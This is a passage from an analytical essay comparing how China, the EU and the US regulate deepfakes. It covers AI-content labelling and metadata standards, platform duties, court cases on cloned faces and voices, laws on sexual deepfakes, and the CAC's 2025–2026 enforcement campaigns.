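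Framing still affected when officials acted or what their rules covered. The Yang Mi video probably explains why the Civil Code has a clause on forgery at all, and the anger over Zao explains the timing of the audiovisual rules. Tencent's new name probably helped to widen the deep synthesis rules. The tools mostly came from whichever institution took up the problem. Consent, which the 2022 draft took from the 2021 privacy statute, is a partial exception.

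### What would settle it

The most useful document would be whatever the unnamed ministries sent the legislature in early 2019, because it would show whether the officials who requested a deepfake clause were worried about harm to actresses or about subversion. The CAC's instructions to its technical committee, if dated, would show whether its interest in deepfakes preceded the scandal.

The 2021 internal drafts of the deep synthesis rules would show when the new term was introduced and whether the scope widened at the same time. Company submissions on the January 2022 draft would help explain the narrower labelling rule, and the ministries' comments might explain the clauses on the nation's image.

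Interviews could provide evidence that documents can't. Advisers on the recommendation rules told Sheehan that a magazine article about delivery riders had led to the clause on workers, but Sheehan reports no comparable testimony for deep synthesis. Advisers who attended those seminars could say which harms came up first and, more importantly, which proposed tools the CAC turned down. If officials rejected a right to compensation or a public archive of authenticated recordings as outside the agency's powers, the institutional explanation would be hard to dispute. If nobody ever mentioned such tools, that would be the best evidence so far for the framing view.

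## How far the labelling and platform duties differ

The drafting history shows more about when Chinese officials acted than about what they wanted a label to do. The finished texts are better evidence of that. A label is compatible with either framing, so the details matter: who adds it, what it records, who may leave it off and who must check for it later.

*The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) describes a "grand bargain" between AI developers and regulators around the world. Developers may build general-purpose tools more or less freely, and in return must help people recognise what the tools make. China, the EU and California have each adopted some version of it.

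### Who has to add the label

Chinese law places most of the duties on the company that runs the AI service. Under the 2022 deep synthesis provisions, that company must mark all its output and conspicuously label anything that might mislead the public. The conspicuous labelling duty applies to five groups of services, including voice cloning, face-swapping and a catch-all for any other service that generates or significantly changes information.

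The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) turned these two duties into detailed instructions. The measures have applied since 1 September 2025, together with a national standard, GB 45438-2025, that fixes the size, position and file format of each label. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains that Chinese national standards can be mandatory or recommended, and this one is mandatory. Article 10 of the measures also requires people who post synthetic media to declare it and to use the platform's labelling tool.

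China requires the toolmaker to add both the embedded label and the visible one, while the EU splits these duties between the toolmaker and the user. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, the current text of the AI Act's transparency article, the provider of an AI system must mark its output in a machine-readable format, and the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system, must disclose that a deepfake is artificial.

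The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who counts as a deployer. A company outside the EU that uses AI to put a celebrity into an advertisement is a deployer if the advertisement appears in the EU. A company that commissions an agency to make the advertisement is not a deployer unless it controls how the agency uses AI. A person who uses AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer either, so Article 50 does not require a visible label on many amateur deepfakes.

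California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), passed in 2024, covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. It applies to images, video and sound but not text. A company must embed a hidden mark in what its system makes, offer users an optional visible label, and provide a free tool that lets anyone check whether its system made a particular file.

The Act was due to apply from January 2026. An October 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved that date to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's Article 50 began to apply. The amendment also added duties for large online platforms and websites that offer AI models for download, starting on 1 January 2027, and for makers of cameras and other recording devices, starting on 1 January 2028.

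The optional visible label suits American speech law. If California required users to caption their own videos, it would invite the compelled-speech objection that helped defeat its disclaimer rule for election satire. A hidden mark that a company adds to its own product's output is probably easier to defend, though a court could still treat it as compelled speech.

### What the label records

The Chinese standard, GB 45438-2025, sets detailed rules for visible labels. A video's label must appear in the opening frame, at an edge or in a corner, and stay on screen for at least two seconds. The text must include "AI" or the Chinese term for it, plus a word meaning generated or synthesised. The height of the lettering must be at least 5 percent of the length of the frame's shortest side, which is 54 pixels on a phone video 1,080 pixels wide. A sound recording can carry a spoken notice or the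 rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

For embedded labels, the standard prescribes a record in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with a picture or video.

| Field | What it stores |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 if the content is AI-made, 2 if it may be, 3 if a platform suspects that it is |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the company whose service made it |
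| ProduceID | That company's unique number for the item |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform that spread it |
| PropagateID | That platform's unique number for the item |
| ReservedCode1 and ReservedCode2 | Optional security data from the producer and the platform, such as a digital signature |

None of these fields holds the user's name, but the record can still lead to it, because the item number points to a company that, under the 2022 provisions, has verified its users' identities and kept logs. However, a file may contain only one such record, with room for one platform, so the record can't show every site a video has passed through.

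The CAC decided not to require hidden marks in text or digital watermarks in multimedia files. It said in its published answers on the measures that these were still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. A watermark is embedded in the picture or sound itself and usually survives changes that destroy metadata, which many programs discard when they convert a file.

The EU takes nearly the opposite approach to embedded labels. Article 50 prescribes no format, but requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking cost into account. The voluntary code of practice provides the detail. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes a multi-layered approach for companies that sign, beginning with digitally signed metadata.

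Sekwenz (2026) reports in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* that the code's second draft, from March 2026, paired metadata with an imperceptible watermark and left other techniques optional. The draft also encouraged companies to record the AI system, its provider, the time and, for altered content, the kind of alteration. For visible labels, it had one icon for content generated entirely by AI and another for existing content modified by AI. The Chinese standard does not make this distinction, so the label "AI-generated" can satisfy it for both an invented street and a real street with added floodwater.

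The code has less legal force than the Chinese standard. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that even signing it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But the EU could make technical rules compulsory later. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the EU's July amendment to the AI Act, requires the Commission to assess whether following the code is enough to satisfy the law. If it is not, the Commission may write common rules itself.

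California's hidden mark must include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and a unique identifier, to the extent feasible. The Chinese record is similar, since both contain a company name and a number, but they differ in what can be learned from the number. California forbids the checking tool to display provenance data that could identify a particular user, and the Act does not require companies to verify who their users are.

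### Who may go without a visible label

Under Article 9 of the Chinese measures, a user can ask for output without a visible label, as a film editor who wants clean footage might. The company may agree if the user agreement makes the user responsible for labelling and for how the material is used. It must then keep a log of recipients for at least six months. The file's metadata must still carry a label, and anyone who later posts the material online has to declare and label it.

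The EU's exceptions depend much more on the content and how people will interpret it. A lighter duty, for example, applies only to works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional. Providers don't have to mark output from standard editing that leaves the substance unchanged. A newspaper doesn't have to disclose AI-written text on public affairs if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

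The Chinese measures contain no clause for satire. According to the CAC's answers, other state rules on news publishing, film-making and literary creation take precedence where they exist, but this leaves the question to other regulators and does not relax the duty. In practice, a Chinese satirist relies on having signed for the footage, whereas a European satirist relies on the audience recognising the joke.

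### A flood that never happened

Suppose someone types a description into a video app and gets a ten-second clip of a flooded main street in a real town that did not flood that day. They export the clip, strip out the metadata and upload it to a very large video platform as genuine footage. The table gives the main duties at each step.

| Step | China | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app reaches users | App store checks whether it generates AI content and how it labels that content | Provider must build marking into the system | Provider must offer a free checking tool |
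| The user makes the clip | App verifies the user's identity and reviews the prompt and the result | No such duty in Article 50 | No such duty in the Act |
| The user exports it | App adds a visible label and metadata | App adds a machine-readable mark; a professional user must also disclose the deepfake | App adds a hidden mark and offers a visible label |
| The user strips the metadata | Illegal, and so is supplying a tool for the purpose | Article 50 has no ban, but the app's mark should be robust | The Act has no ban on users doing so, but the app's mark should be very hard to remove |
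| The platform receives it | Must check for metadata, ask the uploader and label what it suspects | May label it as one way of reducing systemic risk | From 2027, must show any provenance data it finds |
| The flood turns out to be false | App and platform must rebut it and report it to the authorities | Platform must act if it is illegal | No duty in the Act to remove it |

China's 2022 provisions require app stores to confirm that an app has completed its security assessment and registration, and its 2025 measures require them to check the app's labelling materials. The nearest Western counterpart is California's rule that, from 2027, sites offering AI models may not knowingly offer systems that fail to embed the marks.

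The rules differ most in what they require when content is uploaded. Article 6 of the Chinese measures sorts synthetic content by how the platform learned of its origin. If the metadata identifies a video as AI-made, the platform must tell viewers that it is synthetic. If there is no such metadata but the uploader declares the video, the platform must tell them that it may be synthetic. If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of generation, it must tell them that the video is suspected of being synthetic. In all three cases, the platform also writes the number for that category, its own name and its item number for the video into the file's metadata.

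Because the uploader did not declare that the flood clip was AI-generated, it can be classed only as a suspected fake, even if the app's "AI-generated" caption is still legible in the corner. Under the rule, a visible label without metadata is grounds only for suspicion. If the uploader had declared it, the notice would still have said only that the clip "may be" AI-generated. The new metadata names the platform, but without the original record it may not lead back to the app, in which case investigators would have to start with the uploader's account.

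If the uploader also cropped out the caption, any notice would depend on the platform's detection software. The measures don't say how good that software must be, so a convincing fake flood could appear without a notice.

In May 2026 the CAC made concealment a little harder. According to the state broadcaster CCTV, uploaders must now choose one of six labels before posting a short video: fictional performance, AI-generated content, marketing, reposted material, personal opinion or "no label needed". Viewers don't see the last one, so a determined hoaxer would choose it, but would then have made a false declaration on the record. When CCTV tested 12 platforms about a month later, ten required the choice, but JD.com and Baidu's Baijiahao let videos through without it.

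Only one of the six labels concerns AI. Many of the videos that the CAC publicised in a July 2026 notice were staged dramas whose makers had not labelled them as fiction, including scenes of a single father delivering takeaways with his child. The CAC is therefore using labels to sort several kinds of unreliable or commercial video, of which synthetic media is one.

In the EU, the result depends first on who made the clip. If an insurance company made it for an advertisement, the company has to disclose that the flood is artificial by the time viewers first see it. If a private person made it as a prank, Article 50 probably requires no visible label. Hosting the clip doesn't make a platform responsible either. The Commission's guidelines exclude platforms that only spread other people's content from the definition of a deployer, and only encourage them to preserve the content's marks. A platform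 that supplies its own video generator is a provider, however, and the July amendment puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of supervising it.

Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, also have duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. They must assess the systemic risks that their services create, including risks to elections and public debate, and take reasonable measures against them. Article 35(1)(k) includes prominent markings on deepfakes among the possible measures, along with an easy way for users to indicate such content. As Sekwenz notes, the Commission's guidelines for elections go further and recommend clear labels that stay attached when others share the content on the same platform. But platforms can choose other ways to reduce the risk.

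The same Act forbids EU governments from imposing a general duty on platforms to monitor what users post. China requires platforms to check every upload for metadata and then look for traces of AI, and a similar European rule would at least come close to breaching that ban.

In practice, European platforms seem to remove synthetic content far more often than they label it. Sekwenz examined the EU database in which platforms record their reasons for restricting content. From September 2023 to April 2026, it contained about 153 million entries classified as synthetic media. About 130 million recorded a removal and 19 million a demotion, which means the platform showed the item to fewer people. Only 1.4 million, or less than 1 percent, recorded a label. These figures are weak evidence about labelling because they count entries instead of videos, platforms may label content without reporting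 it, and platforms may have acted for reasons other than the content being synthetic.

California's 2027 rule requires large platforms to look for provenance data that follows widely adopted technical specifications, let users inspect it, and avoid knowingly stripping it out. It does not require them to judge whether content without such data is synthetic, so a platform would have nothing to show users if the metadata was gone and no other mark survived.

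Labelling videos on suspicion can discredit real footage. If a town floods and a platform's software flags a resident's shaky phone video, the Chinese rules require a notice that the video is suspected of being synthetic. Officials who want to play down the flood could then cite the platform's notice to dismiss the video, an example of the liar's dividend. Earlier labelling systems have made many such mistakes. Sekwenz cites a study of TikTok's covid-19 warnings in which 37.3 percent of the videos examined had a warning although their content was benign. The Chinese measures forbid anyone to harm others through improper labelling, but they contain no procedure for appealing against a "suspected" notice.

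### Whether the labels trace the maker or inform the viewer

Arguably, Chinese labels help the state find who made the content, while European labels help viewers judge it. The wording of the rules supports the claim about Chinese labels fairly well.

The CAC explained that the 2025 measures should settle which content is synthetic, who generated it and where it came from. Viewers mainly need to know whether content is synthetic, but investigators need all three answers. Article 12 requires companies to share labelling information to help prevent and fight crime. CCTV similarly described the aim of the six labels as making every video's source traceable and somebody answerable for it.

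The exception for unlabelled output is better evidence than any of these statements because it shows which purpose takes priority when the two conflict. A user can get the provider to leave out the notice to viewers, at least until the material goes online, but not the metadata or the log.

Still, a regulator interested only in tracing would have made watermarks compulsory, because a hoaxer can remove metadata in seconds, and would have had little use for notices to viewers. Under GB 45438-2025, visible labels mainly alert the public, and embedded labels mainly record information about the content. In a June 2026 commentary for the state news site China.com.cn, Zhang Xiaowen defended the short-video rules partly as protection for the public's right to know, and noted that people no longer assume that what they see is real.

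The second half of the contrast describes the EU's aims correctly but is misleading about its rules. Much of Article 50 is written from the viewer's position. A deepfake is content that would falsely appear authentic to a person, disclosure must be clear and accessible, and the exception for art depends on the work being evidently art. The embedded marks identify a tool more readily than a person, and the AI Act does not require the toolmaker to verify users. But China's rules would show viewers a notice in more cases, because they cover amateurs, require the app itself to add the visible label and make platforms look for synthetic content that uploaders hide. A Chinese viewer of the flood clip has a reasonable chance of seeing a warning, while a European viewer's chance depends largely on what the platform chooses to do.

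The official reasons overlap too. According to the Commission's guidelines, Article 50 is meant to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation and fraud, and to protect democratic processes and trust in society. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) also mentions the erosion of trust in public information. The EU's list includes fraud and impersonation, supposedly the Chinese concerns, while the CAC said that labels should help users to recognise false information. Both sides also considered commerce. The CAC wanted safety at reasonable cost, and the EU code's stated objective, which Munch quotes, begins with improving the internal market and promoting the uptake of AI.

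California has the clause that best fits the epistemic frame. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones sold in the state must let users embed a mark showing that a device captured a recording. This helps to prove that a genuine video is genuine, which Article 50 and the Chinese measures do not do because they deal only with synthetic content. Somebody persuaded by Rini's argument about recordings should want such a rule, though one state's statute is weak evidence of a general Western framing.

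The rules differ more in the duties surrounding the labels than in the labels themselves, and the two rival explanations account for those differences better than framing does. China attached its labels to identity checks, logs and platform inspections that its internet rules already required. The EU left platforms a choice of measures under a law that forbids general monitoring, and California left the visible label to the speaker. Even if European legislators had feared deepfakes exactly as the CAC does, they would have had to find a way around that ban before they could copy Article 6.

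## Whether protecting faces and voices is distinctively Chinese

A label can show viewers that a face is synthetic, but not whether the person it belongs to agreed to its use. China's Civil Code governs that consent. According to the framing view, this concern for the person copied sets the Chinese approach apart. If that were right, Western law would lack image rights or treat them as secondary.

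Some Western image rights are more than a century old. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by a young woman whose portrait a flour company had printed on 25,000 posters without her consent. The state passed a statute the next year that still lets people sue over the use of their pictures in advertising. Germany has required consent to publish a person's portrait since 1907. So the comparison has to be about whose face the law protects, against which uses, and what the victim must prove.

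### How a claim works under the Civil Code

Article 1019 of China's Civil Code forbids anyone to infringe a person's likeness by defacing it or by forging it with information technology. Legislators added the forgery clause in 2019. The article also forbids making, using or publishing a likeness without consent, unless another law allows it. A likeness is any outward image by which people can identify the person, not only a photograph. Article 1023 extends these protections to voices by analogy, according to China Services Info's *Top court upholds voice rights, curbs AI misuse*.

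If a gym advertises with an AI-made double of one of its members, the member can sue under China's Civil Code, but must show that people can recognise the double and that the gym used it without consent. Peng and Lee (2025) point out in *Reimagining U.S. Tort Law for Deepfake Harms* that the member doesn't have to prove that the advertisement was false, that the gym acted from malice, or that it made money. The court can order the gym to stop, apologise and pay for financial loss and serious emotional distress. The Code permits some uses without consent, including unavoidable ones in news reporting, but its list does not mention parody.

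China's 1986 civil statute barred the use of a person's portrait only if the purpose was profit. The Civil Code that replaced it dropped that condition, so Chinese law became less focused on commerce just as deepfakes arrived. That fits poorly with the idea that commerce was central to how China saw the problem.

Chinese courts can order a company that is not at fault to stop using someone's face, but they usually require fault before awarding damages. In its 2026 guidance on AI disputes, the Supreme People's Court instructs judges to require fault unless a statute provides otherwise. Peng and Lee's comparison of Chinese liability to strict liability, under which a defendant pays even without being at fault, is therefore probably too strong.

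### The AI-voice case and the limits of recognition

The Beijing Internet Court drew that distinction in its April 2024 ruling on a cloned voice. A voice artist surnamed Yin had made recordings for a media company, which passed them to a software developer that used them to build a text-to-speech product. Yin's voice then appeared in online audiobooks Yin had never recorded. Yin sued five companies, according to China Daily's *SPC upholds voice rights, curbs AI misuse* (2025). The claim was for 600,000 yuan (about $85,000), according to a case summary by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

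The judges reasoned that a person's voice is unique and stable and brings that person to mind. Yin's rights therefore covered the synthetic voice as long as listeners could connect it with Yin by its tone, intonation and pronunciation. Owning the recordings did not give the media company permission to clone the voice in them. The court ordered the media company and the developer to pay 250,000 yuan. Three other defendants, which had sold or used the product without fault, owed no damages.

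In May 2025 the Supreme People's Court named the ruling a "typical case". National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025) compares that to an American court marking a decision as precedent, although China has no formal system of binding precedent.

The recognition requirement can also defeat a claim. In another 2024 case, a face-swapping app had used a woman's videos as templates, removing her face so that users could insert their own. The Beijing Internet Court found no infringement of her likeness because viewers could not recognise her without her face. But she won on the ground that the company had processed her facial data without consent. Peng and Lee cite the ruling for its distinction between likeness and personal information.

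In March 2026 the same court held that an unauthorised face swap remains unlawful even after the image is modified, according to *China's Top Court Made Recognisability the Deepfake Test* (Bhatia, 2026), which cites the news site Rest of World. This makes it harder to avoid liability by retouching a face, though it is still unclear how much retouching would be enough.

A court can also find a wrong when the person shown is not the one suing. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) describes a separate March 2026 ruling by a Beijing court on AI videos claiming that a deceased livestreaming host had relied on pills and alcohol to work. The host's agency sued over the damage to its own reputation. The court ordered the user to apologise and pay compensation, and counted the lack of an AI label and sources against the user.

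### The Supreme People's Court's opinion of September 2026

On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued general guidance on AI disputes in a 24-article opinion, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*. Article 4 uses recognisability as the test for both faces and voices. It treats it as a wrong to create a recognisable digital figure of somebody without consent and then use or publish it, or to train on somebody's voice without consent and produce a synthetic voice that people can recognise as theirs.

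Bhatia, whose article appears on the website of a company that sells deepfake detection, reads the voice rule as making unauthorised training an infringement in itself. But the rule also requires that the result be a recognisable synthetic voice. Unlike the rule for faces, it doesn't require anyone to use or publish the result. So a person who clones a singer's voice and keeps the file private could be liable, though proving a loss would be hard.

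Article 6 gives developers more freedom. They can generally train a model on personal information that is already lawfully public, within reasonable limits, unless the person has expressly refused. A developer may therefore be free to train a general model on public interviews with an actor, but not to use them to copy the actor's voice.

Under Article 7, a company whose AI generates content that infringes a person's personality rights becomes liable if it fails to act promptly after that person gives notice. The opinion sets no deadline in hours. The notice must include initial evidence and the person's real identity. Users who deliberately prompt a system to produce such content are liable too. The court's newspaper, People's Court Daily, presents the notice rule as an application of Article 1195 of the Civil Code, which already required online services to act on complaints. The opinion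 extends that rule from companies that host content to companies whose software generates it.

Article 8 covers injunctions, which the Civil Code already allowed where delay could cause irreparable harm. China Youth Daily reports that Si Yanli, a deputy director of the court's research office, illustrated it with a victim whose face is spreading in a sexual video. Waiting for a judgment does little to help such a person. A judge can order the user to stop, and can order the platform or the AI company to act as well. A year earlier, according to MLex's *China's top court to step up injunction enforcement to protect personality rights* (2025), the court had planned to make more use of these injunctions.

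The opinion created no new rights. Its reference number, Fa Fa [2026] No. 10, belongs to a different series from the court's formal judicial interpretations, which judges can cite as binding law. Bhatia is right that reports of a "ban" overstate the opinion's effect. The opinion is still good evidence of how Chinese judges will decide cases, because the court that issued it hears the final appeals.

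### Wen Zhengrong and the fake livestreams

In November 2025, merchants used clones of the actress Wen Zhengrong to sell goods in livestreams. She had a strong claim under these rules because the clones were recognisable and she had not consented. Li Ya, a Beijing lawyer whom Jiang interviewed, thought the sellers had probably violated Wen's portrait rights, and perhaps her right to reputation if they made exaggerated claims in her name.

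That claim was hard to use in practice. Wen's team reported about 50 impersonating accounts in one day, and some reappeared in new forms after platforms removed them. Her staff had to gather evidence each time, while a merchant needed only a short clip and a video-editing app with AI functions to make a fake. Some merchants also covered the required AI label or hid it in a corner.

Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, said it had removed more than 10,000 videos faking Wen's likeness and voice for marketing. Its operator denied that the livestreams had taken place on the platform. By December, Douyin had also built a database of well-known people's portraits to help detect impersonation, according to People's Daily (2025). The newspaper described a similar fraud, a fake video of a famous athlete advertising eggs from the athlete's home town. One linked product had sold more than 47,000 units.

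The shoppers have a separate claim. In its opinion, the Supreme People's Court tells judges to support consumers who ask for punitive damages when selling with a faked celebrity amounts to fraud. Chinese consumer law sets these damages at three times the price, or 500 yuan (about $70) if that is more. Few people would sue for 500 yuan over a box of eggs, but the total could be serious for a merchant facing thousands of buyers.

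Wen's case involved a stolen face, fraud and the sale of goods, as one would expect from the framing view. But Wen first complained about the effect on the audience, saying "These AI tactics confuse the public," and only then mentioned the infringement of her likeness. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the Supreme People's Court's research office, also started with viewers who can't tell real from fake, saying, in Xinhua's translation, "We cannot expect every consumer to become an expert at spotting deception." Zhou's remedy was legal liability, whereas an American commentator might have proposed media literacy.

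### What an American victim must prove

An American actress in Wen's position would also have a good claim in most states. The right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their identity, and American courts first recognised it by name in 1953, in a dispute between chewing-gum companies over baseball players' pictures. *人格标识商品化权研究*, a Chinese study of the commercial use of personal identity, traces the concept to that case and considers how China should protect the same interest.

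Voices had some protection too. In the 1980s Ford's advertising agency asked the singer Bette Midler to perform in a commercial. She declined, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that California law prohibited deliberately imitating a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

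Yin might well have lost under that rule, since few people outside the audiobook business recognize narrators by voice. Peng and Lee find that some American courts require proof that a person's identity already had commercial value, and that protection of the voice varies between states. In many states the right covers only commercial uses, which leaves out most fake pornography.

Other American legal claims are little help. In a defamation case the victim must show that viewers would take the deepfake as a statement of fact, so a caption labelling the video as fake may defeat the claim, even though the victim is still humiliated. A public figure must also prove that the publisher knew the content was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Some states allow a claim for "false light", an offensive and misleading portrayal, but this raises similar problems. The maker is often anonymous,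 and Section 230 usually prevents the victim from suing the platform instead.

Although Peng and Lee argue for reform and stress what the law lacks, the gaps they describe follow from the elements of each legal claim. American law protected faces and voices long before deepfakes existed, but mainly as a celebrity's asset or against use in a false statement. It had no general rule against using an ordinary person's face without consent.

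### Sexual images

American legislators began filling the gap with laws on sexual deepfakes. In 2019, the year that Texas banned deceptive election deepfakes, Virginia made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes maliciously and California gave the people depicted a right to sue. Western lawmakers therefore acted on both harms within months of each other, rather than starting with elections.

Congress's only broad law on deepfakes to date, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, is also about sexual images. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish real or AI-made intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. It covers a synthetic image only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic one, so it excludes an obvious cartoon. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

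Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. The person shown can demand removal but can't sue the platform or the maker under the Act.

The DEFIANCE bill would let people sue those who make or share sexual deepfakes of them, for up to $150,000, or more in aggravated cases. The Senate passed a version in July 2024, but it lapsed without a House vote. The Senate passed the bill again in January 2026, after the row over Grok's sexualised images, and sent it to the House. That same month Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over sexual deepfakes made without her consent, according to a digest by the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. Because the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives victims no right to sue, such suits must rely on other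 law.

A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to make it a crime to share manipulated sexual images without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. They have until June 2027 to do so.

Chinese authorities have prosecuted sexual deepfakes without a special statute of this kind. Peng and Lee describe a man who was sentenced to more than seven years in prison for making and distributing deepfake pornography, in a judgment that also found he had violated personal information rights. The Chinese offence is closer to a ban on obscene material than to a law on consent, so it protects both public morals and the victim.

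### Voices as property

The ELVIS Act, in force in Tennessee since July 2024, protects a person's readily identifiable voice, whether actual or simulated. It also covers companies that distribute software whose main purpose is to produce unauthorised copies. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on its artist's behalf, which suggests that the law protects more than the artist's dignity.

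Tennessee's lawmakers were worried about singers before they chose a property right to protect them, which fits the view that framing shaped the rules. In April 2023 a song with cloned voices of the musicians Drake and the Weeknd spread widely online, and the following January the governor announced a bill to protect voices, alongside representatives of the music industry. But Tennessee had already made a person's name and likeness a property right in 1984, with Elvis Presley's estate in mind, and the new law added voices and AI tools to that statute.

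The NO FAKES bill, which senators and representatives reintroduced in April 2025, would create a similar right nationwide. The right would cover realistic digital copies of anyone's voice or appearance and would continue after death. The bill would require platforms to remove copies after notice, with exceptions for news, documentaries and parody.

Even an American legislator who cared only about dignity would have good reason to call a voice property, because Section 230 doesn't apply to intellectual property law and so can't protect a platform from such a claim. In 2021 one federal appeals court let a newsreader sue Facebook on this basis over an advertisement that used her photograph, but another court had earlier read the exception as covering only federal intellectual property law. The NO FAKES bill would settle the question for digital copies by classifying the right it creates as intellectual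 property.

Denmark's government also chose copyright law, although Section 230 was not a concern there. In June 2025 it announced a bill, with broad support in parliament, that would let people object to realistic digital imitations of their body, face or voice published without their consent. Celebrities and ordinary people would have the same right, which would last until 50 years after death, and parody and satire would remain lawful. The government planned for the law to take effect on 31 March 2026.

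The table sets out what each measure requires.

| Measure | Status | Who can act | What they must show | Interest mainly protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Code, Articles 1019 and 1023 (China) | In force since January 2021 | Person copied; close relatives after death | Recognisable copy, no consent | Dignity, with some commercial value |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | In force; platform duties since May 2026 | Prosecutors and regulator; person shown can demand removal | Intimate image of an identifiable person, no consent | Sexual privacy |
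| ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | In force since July 2024 | Person copied, estate or record company | Unauthorised use of an identifiable voice or likeness | Commercial value |
| DEFIANCE bill (US) | Passed by the Senate in January 2026 | Person shown | Sexual deepfake, no consent | Sexual privacy |
| NO FAKES bill (US) | Reintroduced in April 2025 | Person copied, heirs or licensee | Realistic digital copy, no authorisation | Commercial value and control |
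| Danish copyright bill | Planned start March 2026 | Person copied; heirs after death | Realistic imitation published without consent | Control over one's own face, body and voice |

### Whether the two sides are converging

Chinese and Western rules are converging on cloned voices and sexual images, and both increasingly expect companies to act once a victim complains. Chinese judges and Tennessee's legislators settled on nearly the same test for a voice. The West did not take this concern from China, though. Commercial image rights came from America, and a German law more than a century older than China's Civil Code contains a close counterpart to the Code's general right against unauthorised portraits.

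The remaining gap is clearest in minor cases. Suppose an office worker puts a colleague's face on a dancing cartoon prince, labels the clip "made with AI", and shares it in a group chat. In China the colleague has a plausible claim, because the face is recognisable and the colleague did not consent. In most American states the colleague probably has no claim, because the clip is not sexual, commercial, or presented as fact. Under the Danish bill, the outcome would depend on whether the clip was realistic and whether it counted as parody.

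The sharpest division on image rights is within the West. German and Danish law, like Chinese law, starts from the person's consent, while the first question in American law is usually whether the copy was sexual, commercial or false. Free speech law explains much of why American protection is narrower, because a general right to forbid others from using one's face would restrict satire, biography and news.

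The record supports the framing view only as a claim about emphasis, and even that is doubtful. American legislators wrote most vividly about elections, but courts blocked several of their election laws, and the deepfake law that Congress did pass protects people in intimate images. The CAC's 2019 rules mentioned likeness only in a list of prohibited content. A reader comparing just those two texts would probably conclude that American lawmakers were more worried about faces than Chinese regulators were.

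## What enforcement shows about each side's priorities

A law can ban many harms, but officials have limited time and must choose which bans to enforce. Those choices can be evidence of a government's priorities in a way that the law's wording can't, because drafters often copy clauses from older rules and some may never be used. This evidence is limited because governments decide which of their enforcement actions to publicise.

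China publishes a lot about its enforcement. The CAC announces totals of deleted posts and punished accounts, and both it and the police release selected cases with the offenders' names partly hidden. The Western record consists mostly of a few investigations, some court rulings and platforms' logs of their own decisions.

### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The CAC does much of its enforcement through special campaigns, which are nationwide, have a fixed end date and are usually named Qinglang ("clear and bright"). The CAC lists the problems it wants dealt with, its local offices press the platforms in their area, and the platforms delete material. The published totals are therefore mostly counts of what companies removed under instruction, and officials probably reviewed few of the items individually.

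The first campaign against AI misuse began in April 2025 and was to last three months. China Daily (2025) reported that the CAC would first remove illegal AI applications and tighten labelling, then turn to people who used AI for impersonation, rumours or pornography. The first phase ended with more than 960,000 items removed, nearly 3,700 accounts closed and more than 3,500 AI products dealt with, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025).

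Shanghai's figures are a reason for some caution about these totals. By 12 June, the city's CAC office had reported removing more than 820,000 posts and taking down about 2,700 AI agents (TechNode, 2025). If both offices counted the same way, Shanghai accounted for about 85 percent of the posts in the national total. That is possible because Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, which carry posts from all over the country, are based there. A national figure can therefore depend heavily on a few platforms and on how hard one local office pressed them.

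Shanghai had concentrated on six kinds of violation, including apps that undress people in photographs, unauthorised copies of faces and voices, and unregistered AI services. The first two concern the person copied, which fits the framing view.

The 2026 campaign was larger and had broader aims. The CAC announced it on 30 April as a four-month drive against AI disinformation, violations of children's rights and the distortion of classic literature, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). It also targeted "digital swill", low-grade AI material with muddled logic or harmful values.

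The CAC's widely reported total of 5.61 million items, from 2 September, covers only the second phase. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) presents it as the figure for the campaign, but the CAC had already counted more than 6 million items by 6 July. HKCNA, a Hong Kong news agency, lists the two phases separately in *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026).

| Phase | Items removed | Accounts punished | AI products, sites and apps dealt with |
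|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 campaign, first phase | 960,000+ | Nearly 3,700 | 3,500+ |
| 2026 campaign, first phase | 6 million+ | 26,000+ | 14,000+ |
| 2026 campaign, second phase | 5.61 million+ | 49,000+ | 2,400+ |

Added together, the two phases of 2026 come to more than 11.6 million items and 75,000 accounts.

Both campaigns began with products and left impersonation and false information to the second phase. In the first phase of 2026, the CAC targeted unregistered large models, weak content filters, missing labels and data poisoning (planting misleading material for AI models to learn from). Huawei responded by adding registration and labelling checks to its app store. A regulator that thought first of victims might have started with impersonation and false information, though it could argue that cleaning up the tools prevents the harm.

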